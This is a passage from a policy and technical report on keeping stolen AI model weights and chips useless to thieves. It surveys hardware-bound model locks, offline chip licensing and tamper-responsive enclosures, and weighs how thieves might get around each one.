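| ViT-B, 100 image categories | Prune 25% of weights | 93% | 1% | 90% |
| BERT, positive or negative reviews | Prune 25% of weights | 93% | 50% | 92% |
| ResNet18, images | 16-bit decimals to 8-bit whole numbers | 90% | 28% | 88% |
| ResNet18, images | 8-bit whole numbers to 8-bit decimals | 47% | 41% | 88% |

In the first four rows, the lock reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, while the same pruning barely affects an unlocked model. The attempt in the last row failed because the two number formats were too similar for training to separate them, and it ruined the model for its lawful user as well. On a BERT grammar task, pruning half the weights did as much damage without the lock as with it, so the pruning results need to be compared with those for the unlocked model.

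A thief can avoid the loss of accuracy by imitating the authorised form in software on the wrong chip, but the model then runs more slowly. Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. A pruned version fell from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second and an 8-bit version from 3,505 to 1,865, so the thief needs almost twice the computing time. RAND estimates that running a stolen model costs very little, so doubling that cost would hardly make the theft less worthwhile, though the slowdown would matter more to a thief who is short of chips.

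### Scrambling the weights with a device fingerprint

A hard lock needs a fingerprint, a value that the authorised hardware can reproduce and other hardware can't. A fingerprint with $b$ bits of unpredictability gives a thief $2^b$ possibilities to try. Clifford and colleagues propose three sources.

The first is the number of clock cycles that a GPU takes to do a fixed series of additions. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, and several GPU models share the same value. The second is the pattern of tiny rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic, whose unpredictability nobody has measured on a large scale. The third is the state of a chip's internal memory when it powers up, which depends on small manufacturing variations. It gives more than 256 bits and can identify a single chip, but Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster that using it requires firmware support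 that is currently missing.

The tests covered three ways of scrambling the weights, all on ResNet18. The model kept its 95.4% accuracy with the right fingerprint, but a wrong one reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than random guessing.

| Transformation | Processor time to try every fingerprint | Time for a 20-bit fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encryption | $0.3 \times 2^b$ seconds | 3.6 days |
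| Shuffling the weights | $2.7 \times 2^b$ seconds | 33 days |
| Encryption with disguised output | $1.3 \times 2^b$ seconds | 16 days |

With standard encryption, a wrong guess at the key produces numbers that don't look like weights, so the thief can reject it immediately. The other two methods produce plausible weights after every guess, so the thief has to run the model to test each one. Clifford and colleagues expect this to matter more for larger models, which are expensive to run.

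Even so, a hundred processors could do 16 days of one processor's guessing in a few hours. A thief who can buy or rent a GPU of the authorised type doesn't need to guess, and the design explicitly excludes that case. A 256-bit fingerprint would be impossible to guess, but standard encryption would then be enough without the disguise.

Fingerprints can also lock out the rightful user. In the published measurements, the same GPU model had different clock values under different software versions. Clifford and colleagues suggest allowing some tolerance for updates and ageing chips, though this would presumably make the fingerprint easier to guess. They say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

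An earlier scheme, DeepLock, uses a key that the owner chooses instead of a quirk of the chip. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, derive a separate key $k_i$ for each weight $w_i$ from one master key, and replace the weight with

$$w_i' = S(w_i \oplus k_i)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means flipping the weight's bits wherever the key has a 1, and $S$ is a fixed substitution table taken from a standard encryption method. The device reverses these steps for every query so that the unlocked model doesn't stay in memory. Alam and colleagues tested three tiny networks, with 86,000 to 1.25 million parameters. Accuracy was unchanged with the right key and, averaged over a hundred wrong keys, no better than guessing. They assume that nobody can read the master key, which sits in a security chip in the same device.

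### Retraining a locked model

A thief with data and computing power may try to train the locked model until it works again. Alam and colleagues tested this with 10% of the original training data, and accuracy never rose above guessing. An earlier lock called HPNN flips the signs of selected values inside the network. Retraining a model locked this way with the same share of the data brought accuracy back to 82% and 79% on two image tasks.

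DeepLock's result is less impressive than it sounds, because a thief with that much data could discard the locked file and train a small network from scratch that would easily beat guessing. A better test is whether the locked file makes training any easier than starting from scratch, and a fully encrypted file shouldn't.

Soft-locked weights still give a thief a head start. When Clifford and colleagues retrained image models locked against 50% pruning, most of the accuracy returned after about five passes through the training data. Models locked against 5% or 25% pruning never quite reached the accuracy of an unlocked model. A locked BERT model recovered about as quickly as an unlocked copy learned the task. In some settings, an attack much cheaper than retraining also restored much of the accuracy. They estimate that removing a soft lock can cost about as much as fine-tuning, the further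 training that adapts a finished model to a task. The need for fine-tuning could stop a thief who has no suitable data, but for a leading model it would cost a small fraction of the original training.

Wang and colleagues found that earlier locks often broke when the owner retrained the model, leaving it up to 87% accurate without the key. Their own scheme removes a small set of influential weights, keeps them as the key, and confines all later updates to them. Without the key, accuracy on a task with 100 image categories was 1.02%. The tests covered image classifiers and BERT-type language models. Trusted hardware again has to store the key.

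### Locks for larger language models

Large language models are harder to spoil because so much in them is redundant. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing a quarter of the layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model makes it only slightly worse. In its tests, applying HPNN to four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters barely reduced their performance in most settings.

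LLA targets a few internal values that have an unusually large influence on the model's answers. One layer's weights are arranged to match a secret order of these values, and a small circuit in the authorised chip uses the key to put the values in that order. Without the key, the models were unusable in every setting tested. A key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1% to the computation.

Li and colleagues also attacked their own lock, allowing two hours per attempt on a single GPU. The attacks returned at most 86% of the protected values to their places with a short key, and at most 38% with the longest. Two hours on one GPU is a very mild test for a lock meant to protect a valuable model. Li and colleagues concede that someone with enough computing power might bypass the lock by distillation. Chipmakers would also have to add the circuit to their products.

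An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while frontier models take up terabytes. Li and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to lock because they contain more of these influential values, but this is still a prediction. The evidence for Clifford's hard locks is much weaker because it comes from one small image classifier.

### A permission for every question

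The locks described so far unlock a model for a device. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme that would unlock it for one question at a time. The scheme, whose name is short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", is meant to let owners publish a model for anyone to download while keeping control of its use.

Suppose that a hospital has downloaded such a model. For each question $x$, its computer would calculate a short code and send this to the owner, while the question itself stayed in the hospital. If the owner approved, it would use a secret key to turn the code into a permission $p_x$ that is valid only for that question. If $M$ is the original model and $M_{\text{oml}}$ the published one, the design requires

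$$d(M_{\text{oml}}(x, p_x), M(x)) \le \epsilon_{\text{utility}}$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two answers are. With a valid permission, the answer must be almost as good as the original's. With any other permission, the distance must exceed a larger threshold, $\epsilon_{\text{robust}}$, so that the answer is of little use. The check also has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that nobody can cut it out, even with every weight in view.

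Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers. They also prove that a secure version is possible if a very strong way of hiding a program's workings, indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for such models, but it is far too slow for practical use. A third result concerns how many permitted answers are enough to train a copy:

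$$N \ge C\,\frac{D + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$D$ measures the complexity of the model, $\varepsilon$ is the error the copier will tolerate, $\delta$ is the chance of failure and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of answers needed. The owner therefore has to limit how many permissions it sells. However, the formula doesn't give a usable limit for a real model, and staying below it wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

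Cheng and colleagues list several ways to build the lock. Ordinary software obfuscation is available now, but they expect determined attackers to break it. Computing on encrypted data would be secure but often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Running the check and the model inside a TEE is the most practical option, but it only adds a permission check to the approach in the previous section.

OML 1.0 detects unreported use of a model but doesn't lock it. The developer trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions, and companies that host it put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then ask public services the secret questions. If a service gives the secret answer but has no record of permission, the host loses its deposit. A host that fails to report a share $\alpha$ of its queries escapes $n$ such tests with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. If it hides 10%, fifty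 tests catch it 99.5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues planted about a thousand of these question-and-answer pairs in a model of around 7 billion parameters with little loss of quality, and in their tests at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning.

In Snyder's terms this is punishment, not denial. A thief who runs the model privately has paid no deposit and never meets an inspector.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) tries to control permissions more directly by giving language models separate keys for general use, coding and mathematics. Without a key, the model's perplexity rises to about a million, which means it predicts the next token about as well as a random guess among a million equally likely tokens.

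### Readable weights in scattered pieces

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged but hides how they fit together. Serving software normally places a model in GPU memory in large, orderly blocks, which makes it easier for anyone who copies that memory from outside to reassemble the model. *CloakLM* instead loads the layers in random order and scatters the pieces across memory, while the authorised software keeps a map of where everything is. It also fills the connection between processor and GPU with dummy traffic to slow down copying.

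CloakLM cut the share of memory laid out in order from 91% to 2.4% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copied memory, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't recover even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. Copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes with the dummy traffic, up from 45 seconds.

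The operator loses little time. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in text generation for models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Scattering the pieces took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the dummy traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 36 seconds to that of the largest.

This could help with the unencrypted memory of NVIDIA's H100. But CloakLM assumes that the server's operating system is trustworthy, because anyone who controls it can read the map, so it would not stop the hospital's dishonest administrator. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and expect determined attackers to find better methods than the ones the team tested.

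### When the key sits beside the model

Ordinary encryption can also tie a model to a particular device. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips outside data centres, the developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key and sends that key in a form that only one device can decrypt. A circuit decrypts the weights on their way from main memory to the AI processor. This method works with any kind of model, requires no retraining, and does not rely on a fingerprint that a software update might change.

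The main advantage of Clifford's hard locks over ordinary encryption is convenience on chips that lack security hardware. They restore the original weights when the model loads, so a thief who copies the running machine's memory gets those weights, just as with ordinary encryption. LLA gives more protection because the weights in memory stay locked even while the model runs, and the chip applies the key internally.

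Locking a model with a key helps only if a thief can't work out the key from the model. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers recovered key information for HPNN from the locked model and its answers, without reading the key from the hardware. The paper concludes that keeping the key secret is "not sufficient". It also points out that a lock may stop a copied model from working elsewhere but still let a thief query the authorised device.

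A model that works without contacting its owner must have its key or fingerprint nearby. Someone who copies the file over a network doesn't get the key, but someone who seizes the data centre gets both and can use the machines. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. A hacker would have no file to copy, but anyone who stole the chip would have a working model, and the owner would have no key to withhold.

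## Chips that stop when their licence runs out

A stolen chip normally works as well for the thief as it did for the owner. Offline licensing would make the chip stop or slow down unless the issuer keeps renewing its licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection. The licence is a small file, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that somebody could carry it to an isolated data centre on a physical drive.

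Two reports proposed the idea for AI chips in January 2024, one from RAND and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Neither gave a detailed design. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), James Petrie worked out the simplest version he could think of, one that a chipmaker might add to existing chips.

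### How the chip counts and checks

Petrie's design changes only the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Each licence contains one chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, so counting cycles measures roughly how long the chip has run. Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which a chip that ticks two billion times a second would use up in just under six days.

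The issuer, probably a government regulator, signs the licence with a private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one.

When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine, then looks for an unused licence. The licence must name this particular chip, have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before, state a sensible allowance and carry a valid signature. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a counter and starts work. The counter falls with every cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it reports an error and does no more computing.

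*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a milder version, RAND's scheme, under which a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired.

Petrie considered counting other things, such as arithmetic operations, but chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and running time is easy to write rules about. Clock cycles are a crude measure, since they use up the allowance even when the chip is doing nothing useful, but the purpose is only to switch chips on or off.

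### What the chip must already have

The design depends on three hardware features. Each blocks a cheap way around the licence that an owner could otherwise repeat on thousands of chips.

| Feature | What it does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Lets the chip start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed | The owner installs altered firmware with no licence check |
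| Rollback protection | Stores the oldest firmware version the chip may run, as a number that can only rise | The owner goes back to genuine firmware from before licensing began |
| Secure non-volatile memory | Keeps the chip's identity and its record of used licences when the power is off, where the owner can't change them | One licence works for ever, or on any number of chips |

Petrie thinks, based on NVIDIA's public documents, that the H100 has all three. The documents don't specify how much of the secure memory is free, and he guesses that it may be only tens or hundreds of bits. This would limit how often the chip could take a new licence. If each licence permanently used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences that last about 18 days each to run for five years.

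For chips with no memory to spare, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it needs permission. The regulator signs that request, and an old approval won't match the next request. The chip then doesn't need to record used licences, but its owner has to contact the regulator and wait for a reply each time, instead of loading licence files received in advance.

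Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could have a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He calls these rough guesses because the internal details of AI chips aren't public. CNAS estimated that stronger protection in the hardware would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

Owners of chips already in use would have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. That might persuade a large cloud company, but it is unlikely to persuade someone with smuggled chips, who has no warranty to lose. The lock would therefore work best on chips that leave the factory with it.

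### Exports to places where chips go missing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It applies licensing to chips exported to countries with a higher risk of theft or of resale to a forbidden destination. CNAS also suggested starting with exports to places where diversion is likely.

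Governments might then have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues doubt the effect would be large. They think a government would need extremely high confidence in the locks before it lifted existing controls, but that locks might make governments less likely to extend the controls to more countries.

They describe research on such licences for AI chips as "nascent" and list many unsolved problems. GPUs already count operations, memory transfers and energy use, but engineers added these counters for debugging and the user can reset them. A licensing meter has to be one the user can't tamper with. It is also hard to store data that the chip must keep through a power cut, because flash memory is slow to write and wears out. Nobody yet knows how well current chips would resist attempts to get around the slowdown itself, or how to manage licences for hundreds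 of thousands of chips at once.

Most of these difficulties arise because chip security has mainly protected users from outsiders, and here the user may be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to retest existing security components before anyone relies on them for licensing.

### How long a licence should last

An illustration with invented figures shows how much computing a thief might get. Suppose that a chip does $10^{15}$ operations a second and has a full 30-day allowance when somebody steals it. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the chip can do at most

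$$10^{15} \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{21}$$

more operations. A thousand such chips can do at most $2.6 \times 10^{24}$. That is about a quarter of $10^{25}$, the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip is in use for around three years. Over three years, the same thousand chips without a lock could do $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so in this example the licence denies the thief about 97% of the computing.

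Most thieves would get less than the maximum. Chips rarely run at full speed, and part of the allowance will usually be gone before the theft. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses whatever remains on its counter when the power goes off, so a thief who pulls chips out of a server gets only the licences stored for later use. Soldiers who seize a data centre and leave the power on also get the rest of the current allowance.

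The next table repeats the calculation for other licence lengths and adds the number of licences an honest company with 100,000 chips would need in a year.

| Length of licence | Most that 1,000 stolen chips could do | Share of their three-year life | Licences a year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations | 0.1% | 36.5 million |
| 7 days | $6.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.6% | 5.2 million |
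| 30 days | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.7% | 1.2 million |
| 90 days | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 8.2% | 410,000 |
| 1 year | $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 33% | 100,000 |

Short licences look much better on this measure, and software could handle most of the renewals. The greater burden on an honest company is the risk that renewals fail to arrive. A chip with a one-day licence stops within a day, so a careful company would keep spares. If each of $N$ chips does $r$ operations a second and has one fresh licence of length $T$ plus $s$ spares, the most a thief can get is

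$$G = N r T (1+s)$$

and the company can keep working for at least $sT$ without hearing from the issuer. Daily licences with 29 spares give the thief exactly as much as a single 30-day licence. What counts is therefore the total unused permission on the site. A company that wants to be able to withstand a week without renewals has to keep a week's computing where a thief could take it.

Owners might also hoard licences in case a regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they send more. His licences have no expiry date, however, so a spare stolen with the chip could still work years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions licences with an expiry date. These would solve the problem, but only if the chip had a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

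### Opening thousands of chips

Because every stolen chip has its own lock, the cost of unlocking $N$ chips is roughly

$$F + Nc$$

where $F$ is the cost of finding a way to defeat the lock and $c$ is the cost of doing it to each chip. If the weakness is in the firmware, $c$ may be close to zero, and the number of chips then offers almost no protection. If somebody has to open each chip and alter it physically, $c$ could be most of the bill.

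Petrie accepts that his firmware lock is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. If, again only as an illustration, a skilled technician needed a week per chip, a team of 20 would take about ten years to unlock 10,000 chips, which would be obsolete long before then. The same team could unlock a few dozen chips in two weeks, which might be enough to run a stolen model but not to train a leading one. O'Gara and colleagues say that training a leading model typically uses more than 100,000 chips.

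Petrie's argument is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of $c$ for a licence lock on an AI chip. The indirect evidence in O'Gara and colleagues' paper is mixed. The smaller parts and extra layers of newer chips make a particular security circuit harder to find and reach, but the instruments for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper. The paper also cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those reports don't describe anyone breaking a lock inside a chip, but they suggest that physical work on large numbers of GPUs can be organised like other factory work.

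A lock in firmware may have a single weak point, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design that scatters thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each circuit checks licences independently and controls a simple function that the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

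The aim is to stop a secret project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips with a budget of around $1 billion, or up to $100,000 per chip. Petrie treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a harder case. The difference matters for smuggled chips because inspections and the fear of losing future supplies may restrain a company that attacks its own chips in secret, but hardly restrain a buyer whose government approves of the attack.

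The scattered circuits can't be added to finished chips. Designing and making a new chip takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Ansari, citing the CNAS researchers' estimates, says it would take another four years after development for enough of the chips in use to have such mechanisms. A sealed enclosure that erases its keys when opened could make physical attacks on either design more expensive.

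### Forged, faulty and fraudulent licences

Some failures unlock many chips at once, and the worst is probably the theft of the regulator's private key. Anyone who had the key could sign valid licences for every chip that accepts it, without physical access to the hardware.

Petrie's main reply is to require several signatures, for example from two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. With six regulators and four required signatures, a thief needs four keys. But if three regulators lose their keys or refuse to sign, nobody gets a licence. His 2025 paper adds that each batch of chips could have its own key, so that one theft would unlock only part of the supply. This is more important in the later design, where the public key is part of the chip's wiring, which protects it from accidental or deliberate changes but also means it can't be replaced after a theft.

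The manufacturer also has a key for signing firmware. Somebody who stole it, or bribed an employee to misuse it, could make firmware without a licence check look genuine. Extra signatures from regulators would not help, because the altered firmware wouldn't check them.

Ordinary mistakes in the firmware could have the same effect. If one official version has a flaw that lets the owner avoid the licence check, any chip that can still run that version is exposed. Petrie recommends thorough testing before release, outside reviewers and rewards for people who report flaws. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer issues a corrected version and owners raise the minimum version number on their chips. Regulators could require evidence of this before renewing a licence. These steps protect honest owners' chips, but a thief who already has a chip with the flawed version can avoid the licence check,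 so he has no reason to update and doesn't need the renewal. O'Gara and colleagues find the short working life of AI chips somewhat reassuring, since each new generation can correct the flaws of the last and attackers then have to start again.

A buyer can also get a genuine licence by lying to the regulator, and no security inside the chip would prevent that. Front companies already practise this kind of deception on a large scale. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese technology firm Huawei allegedly used them to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

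Licences that last a month do force a front company to keep up its deception every month, though. Under ordinary export controls, it has to deceive the seller only once, and the chip then works for the rest of its life. Petrie proposes surprise inspections, after which the regulator would stop licensing any missing chips. How much inspections achieve depends on how many inspectors there are and whether the host country lets them in. Regulators could also make renewal depend on reports of a chip's location or activity.

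### When lawful users are cut off

A licence system can also fail by stopping chips that nobody has stolen. A broken connection, a fault at the issuer or an attack on its computers could prevent renewals from arriving. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, each chip would stop permanently when its allowance ran out.

In case the network fails, Petrie recommends licences that last at least several days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices. He also recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several distant places in case the key is lost. Each backup needs strong protection, because somebody might steal the key from it. The licence-checking circuits could also be faulty. Petrie expects chipmakers to handle this as they do for the many other components they buy from outside suppliers.

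Letting the chip keep some functions would reduce the harm. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip without a current licence could still be allowed a basic set of safe functions. A hospital might then keep a small diagnostic model running through an outage. Thieves could use the same functions, so the set would have to exclude most of what makes the chip worth stealing.

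NVIDIA already has to deal with outages in the commercial licensing system for its software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines, each of which needs a licence. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance falls to an idle level. A machine that had a licence and then lost contact with NVIDIA's online licence service keeps full capability for seven days by default. Full performance returns as soon as a licence arrives. The seven-day allowance gives customers ample time to fix a network fault, but it would also give a thief a week of use.

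### Licences on chips now on sale

NVIDIA's system is the closest thing on the market to offline licensing for AI chips, but its virtualisation software, not the chip, enforces the licence. A thief who used the GPU without that software wouldn't need a licence.

In April 2026, Ansari rated tamper-resistant metering and licence-based off-switches as still needing research and development, meaning that both were technically plausible but had no working prototype. By that assessment, no AI chip then on sale enforced such a licence in its own hardware. Smuggling has continued. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American senators that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

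O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial example of licensing. Customers bought a server processor with some features switched off and paid for a licence to activate them. Intel appears to have abandoned the scheme. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the project's public software archive closed to further work in November 2025 and that most of the documents disappeared from Intel's website. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits already in the processor they had bought.

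That is a commercial failure and doesn't show that such locks are easy to break. But buyers of a licensed AI chip would have more to complain about, because the licence would control the whole chip rather than just some extras. Petrie answers that chipmakers might gain customers whom export rules would otherwise forbid them to supply. Those customers may well accept a locked chip, since they can't legally get an unlocked one. Other buyers have little reason to choose a locked chip unless the law requires every chip to have the lock.

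## Hardware that erases its keys or destroys itself when opened

An owner can encrypt a model or license a chip, but the keys are often stored in the hardware, where a thief can open the device and look for them. With tamper response, a sensor detects that someone is breaking into the case, and a circuit immediately erases the keys before the thief can reach them, a step called zeroization. The device can then no longer decrypt anything it holds. It also can't sign an attestation report, so no key service will send it a new key.

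Tamper evidence, such as a torn seal or a camera recording, shows an inspector that somebody has opened a device, which is little use against a thief who never returns it. Tamper resistance makes the device hard to open or read. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), tamper responses range from deleting the secrets on a chip to permanent self-destruction.

### Security modules and nuclear weapons

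Banks have relied on tamper response for decades. A hardware security module is a sealed computer that stores keys and performs every operation that uses them, such as checking customers' PINs at cash machines. The American standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible signs. Level 3 requires the module to erase its keys when somebody opens a cover, and level 4 requires an envelope that detects a break-in from any side.

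According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), only four devices on sale held the top rating in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Gekker and colleagues add that the rating standard doesn't explicitly cover attacks by states.

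In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons that the United States had stationed with its NATO allies, some of them under very light guard. The order was National Security Action Memorandum 160. With these locks, called permissive action links, soldiers could guard and move a weapon but couldn't arm it without a code that higher command kept elsewhere. Published accounts describe later versions that shut the weapon down after too many wrong codes, and sensors that disable some weapons when somebody breaks in. A stolen bomb would still be valuable to a thief, because it contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

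### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed proposal for AI chips is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned three reports on it, published in 2025. FlexHEG is mainly meant to let companies and governments prove how they use their chips without revealing their models, but the same hardware could also make a stolen chip or model useless.

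FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small computer that checks the chip's work against a set of rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. In the version that Petrie and Aarne propose for stronger guarantees, all data and instructions must pass through it before reaching the chip. It also controls the encryption of outgoing data, so someone who taps the cables between chips can't read what they carry. It can be much less powerful than the chip it checks. For a Blackwell GPU, which has 192 main processing blocks, Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor that can repeat the work of one block as a spot check. The design would be open source so that rival states could check it for hidden controls.

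The enclosure seals in the AI chip, the guarantee processor and their memory. It can detect a break-in by monitoring a conductive mesh in its walls, because damage changes the mesh's electrical properties. It then wipes all the secrets on both processors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This would prevent a government from using it as a kill switch, but also prevent owners from using it to wipe a stolen machine.

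How much the thief loses depends on which secrets the chip needs in order to work.

| What the device erases | What the thief loses | What the thief may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights in memory | The running model | Encrypted copies on disk |
| Keys to the stored model | The means to open those copies on this machine | A file to keep in case the key leaks elsewhere |
| The private key for signing reports | Proof that the device is genuine | A chip that can do ordinary calculations |
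| The key to the chip's own firmware | The ability to start the chip | A working chip, if the firmware leaks |

Erasing the first three protects the weights but doesn't necessarily make the chip useless, because a thief can run a freely downloadable model without attestation. Encrypting the firmware would help, but Petrie and Aarne warn that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy, which would make every chip usable again. They want the tamper response to disable the chip permanently so that a thief can't use its computing power.

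### Heat, cables and repairs

An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater and far more than a bank's security module. O'Gara and colleagues write that an enclosure for AI chips has to let this heat out without weakening the barrier. The fast connections between chips also have to pass through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to get air or coolant through it, but every opening gives an attacker another place to try to break in.

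One enclosure could hold anything from a single chip to a whole rack or even an entire data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around each type of chip. But an attacker who breaks into one gets many chips, and for security nobody should open an enclosure again after sealing it, even for repairs.

That is a serious restriction, because hardware in large AI clusters fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults accounted for 78% of the unexpected stops. Suppose that each chip has an independent 5% chance of failing in a year, which is an invented figure. The chance of at least one failure in a sealed rack of 72 chips is then

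$$1 - 0.95^{72} \approx 97.5\%$$

Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so the rack can keep working after a few failures. This is easier when the chips connect through central switches than when each chip passes data to its neighbours.

### What remains to be built

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. They outlined a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. It included 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data centres, 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor, and about 24 for software to describe and check what the chips compute.

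Petrie and Aarne estimated that if chipmakers built flexHEG into their own designs, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in leading AI development. Adding flexHEG parts to existing chips would be faster, but the parts might be easier for an attacker to remove.

The plan covers only an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering. It gives stronger physical protection a lower priority because companies would probably develop it anyway to protect weights. An enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a state might need a separate project, perhaps by governments with access to classified research. The plan therefore doesn't estimate the cost of this stronger protection, which is what's most needed to make stolen models and chips worthless to the thief.

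Gekker and colleagues describe a device aimed more directly at weight theft, a secure weight module that would store and run a model inside a sealed box able only to answer queries. It would be much harder to build than a bank's security module because the box has to contain what is effectively a full GPU. They cite estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, the same range CNAS gave for stronger protection in chips. They expect the complete module to take several years. Even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers.

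*SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for tamper protection wherever weights exist unencrypted, including the circuits that do the arithmetic, and not just in the part of the chip that holds the keys. The standard assumes attackers with up to $1 billion to spend and the equivalent of a thousand specialists. It leaves the choice of sensors and responses to each organisation, and advises AI companies to approach chipmakers early because such features take years to develop.

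Sensors are further along. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) presents a circuit that sends electrical pulses through a protective mesh and uses the echoes as a fingerprint. The components cost less than €10, and the mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board. The prototype was tested against several types of advanced attack and detected all of them, which is good evidence that a sensor can be both cheap and sensitive. A data centre also needs a sensor that can run for years beside hot, vibrating machinery without raising false alarms, and greater sensitivity may make that harder.

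### Destroying the chip

Some researchers want tampering to trigger the chip's physical destruction. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has supported work on chips that break when someone tries to analyse them. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, describes tests of physical destruction on GPUs and argues that it gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys, because an attacker with enough time might still recover secrets or copy the design from an intact chip. But the talk acknowledges that users would need permits, trained staff, containment, approval for transport and a safe way to dispose of old hardware.

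| | Erasing keys | Physical destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Sensors, a power source and a way to reload keys | The same sensors, plus containment, permits, training and replacement chips |
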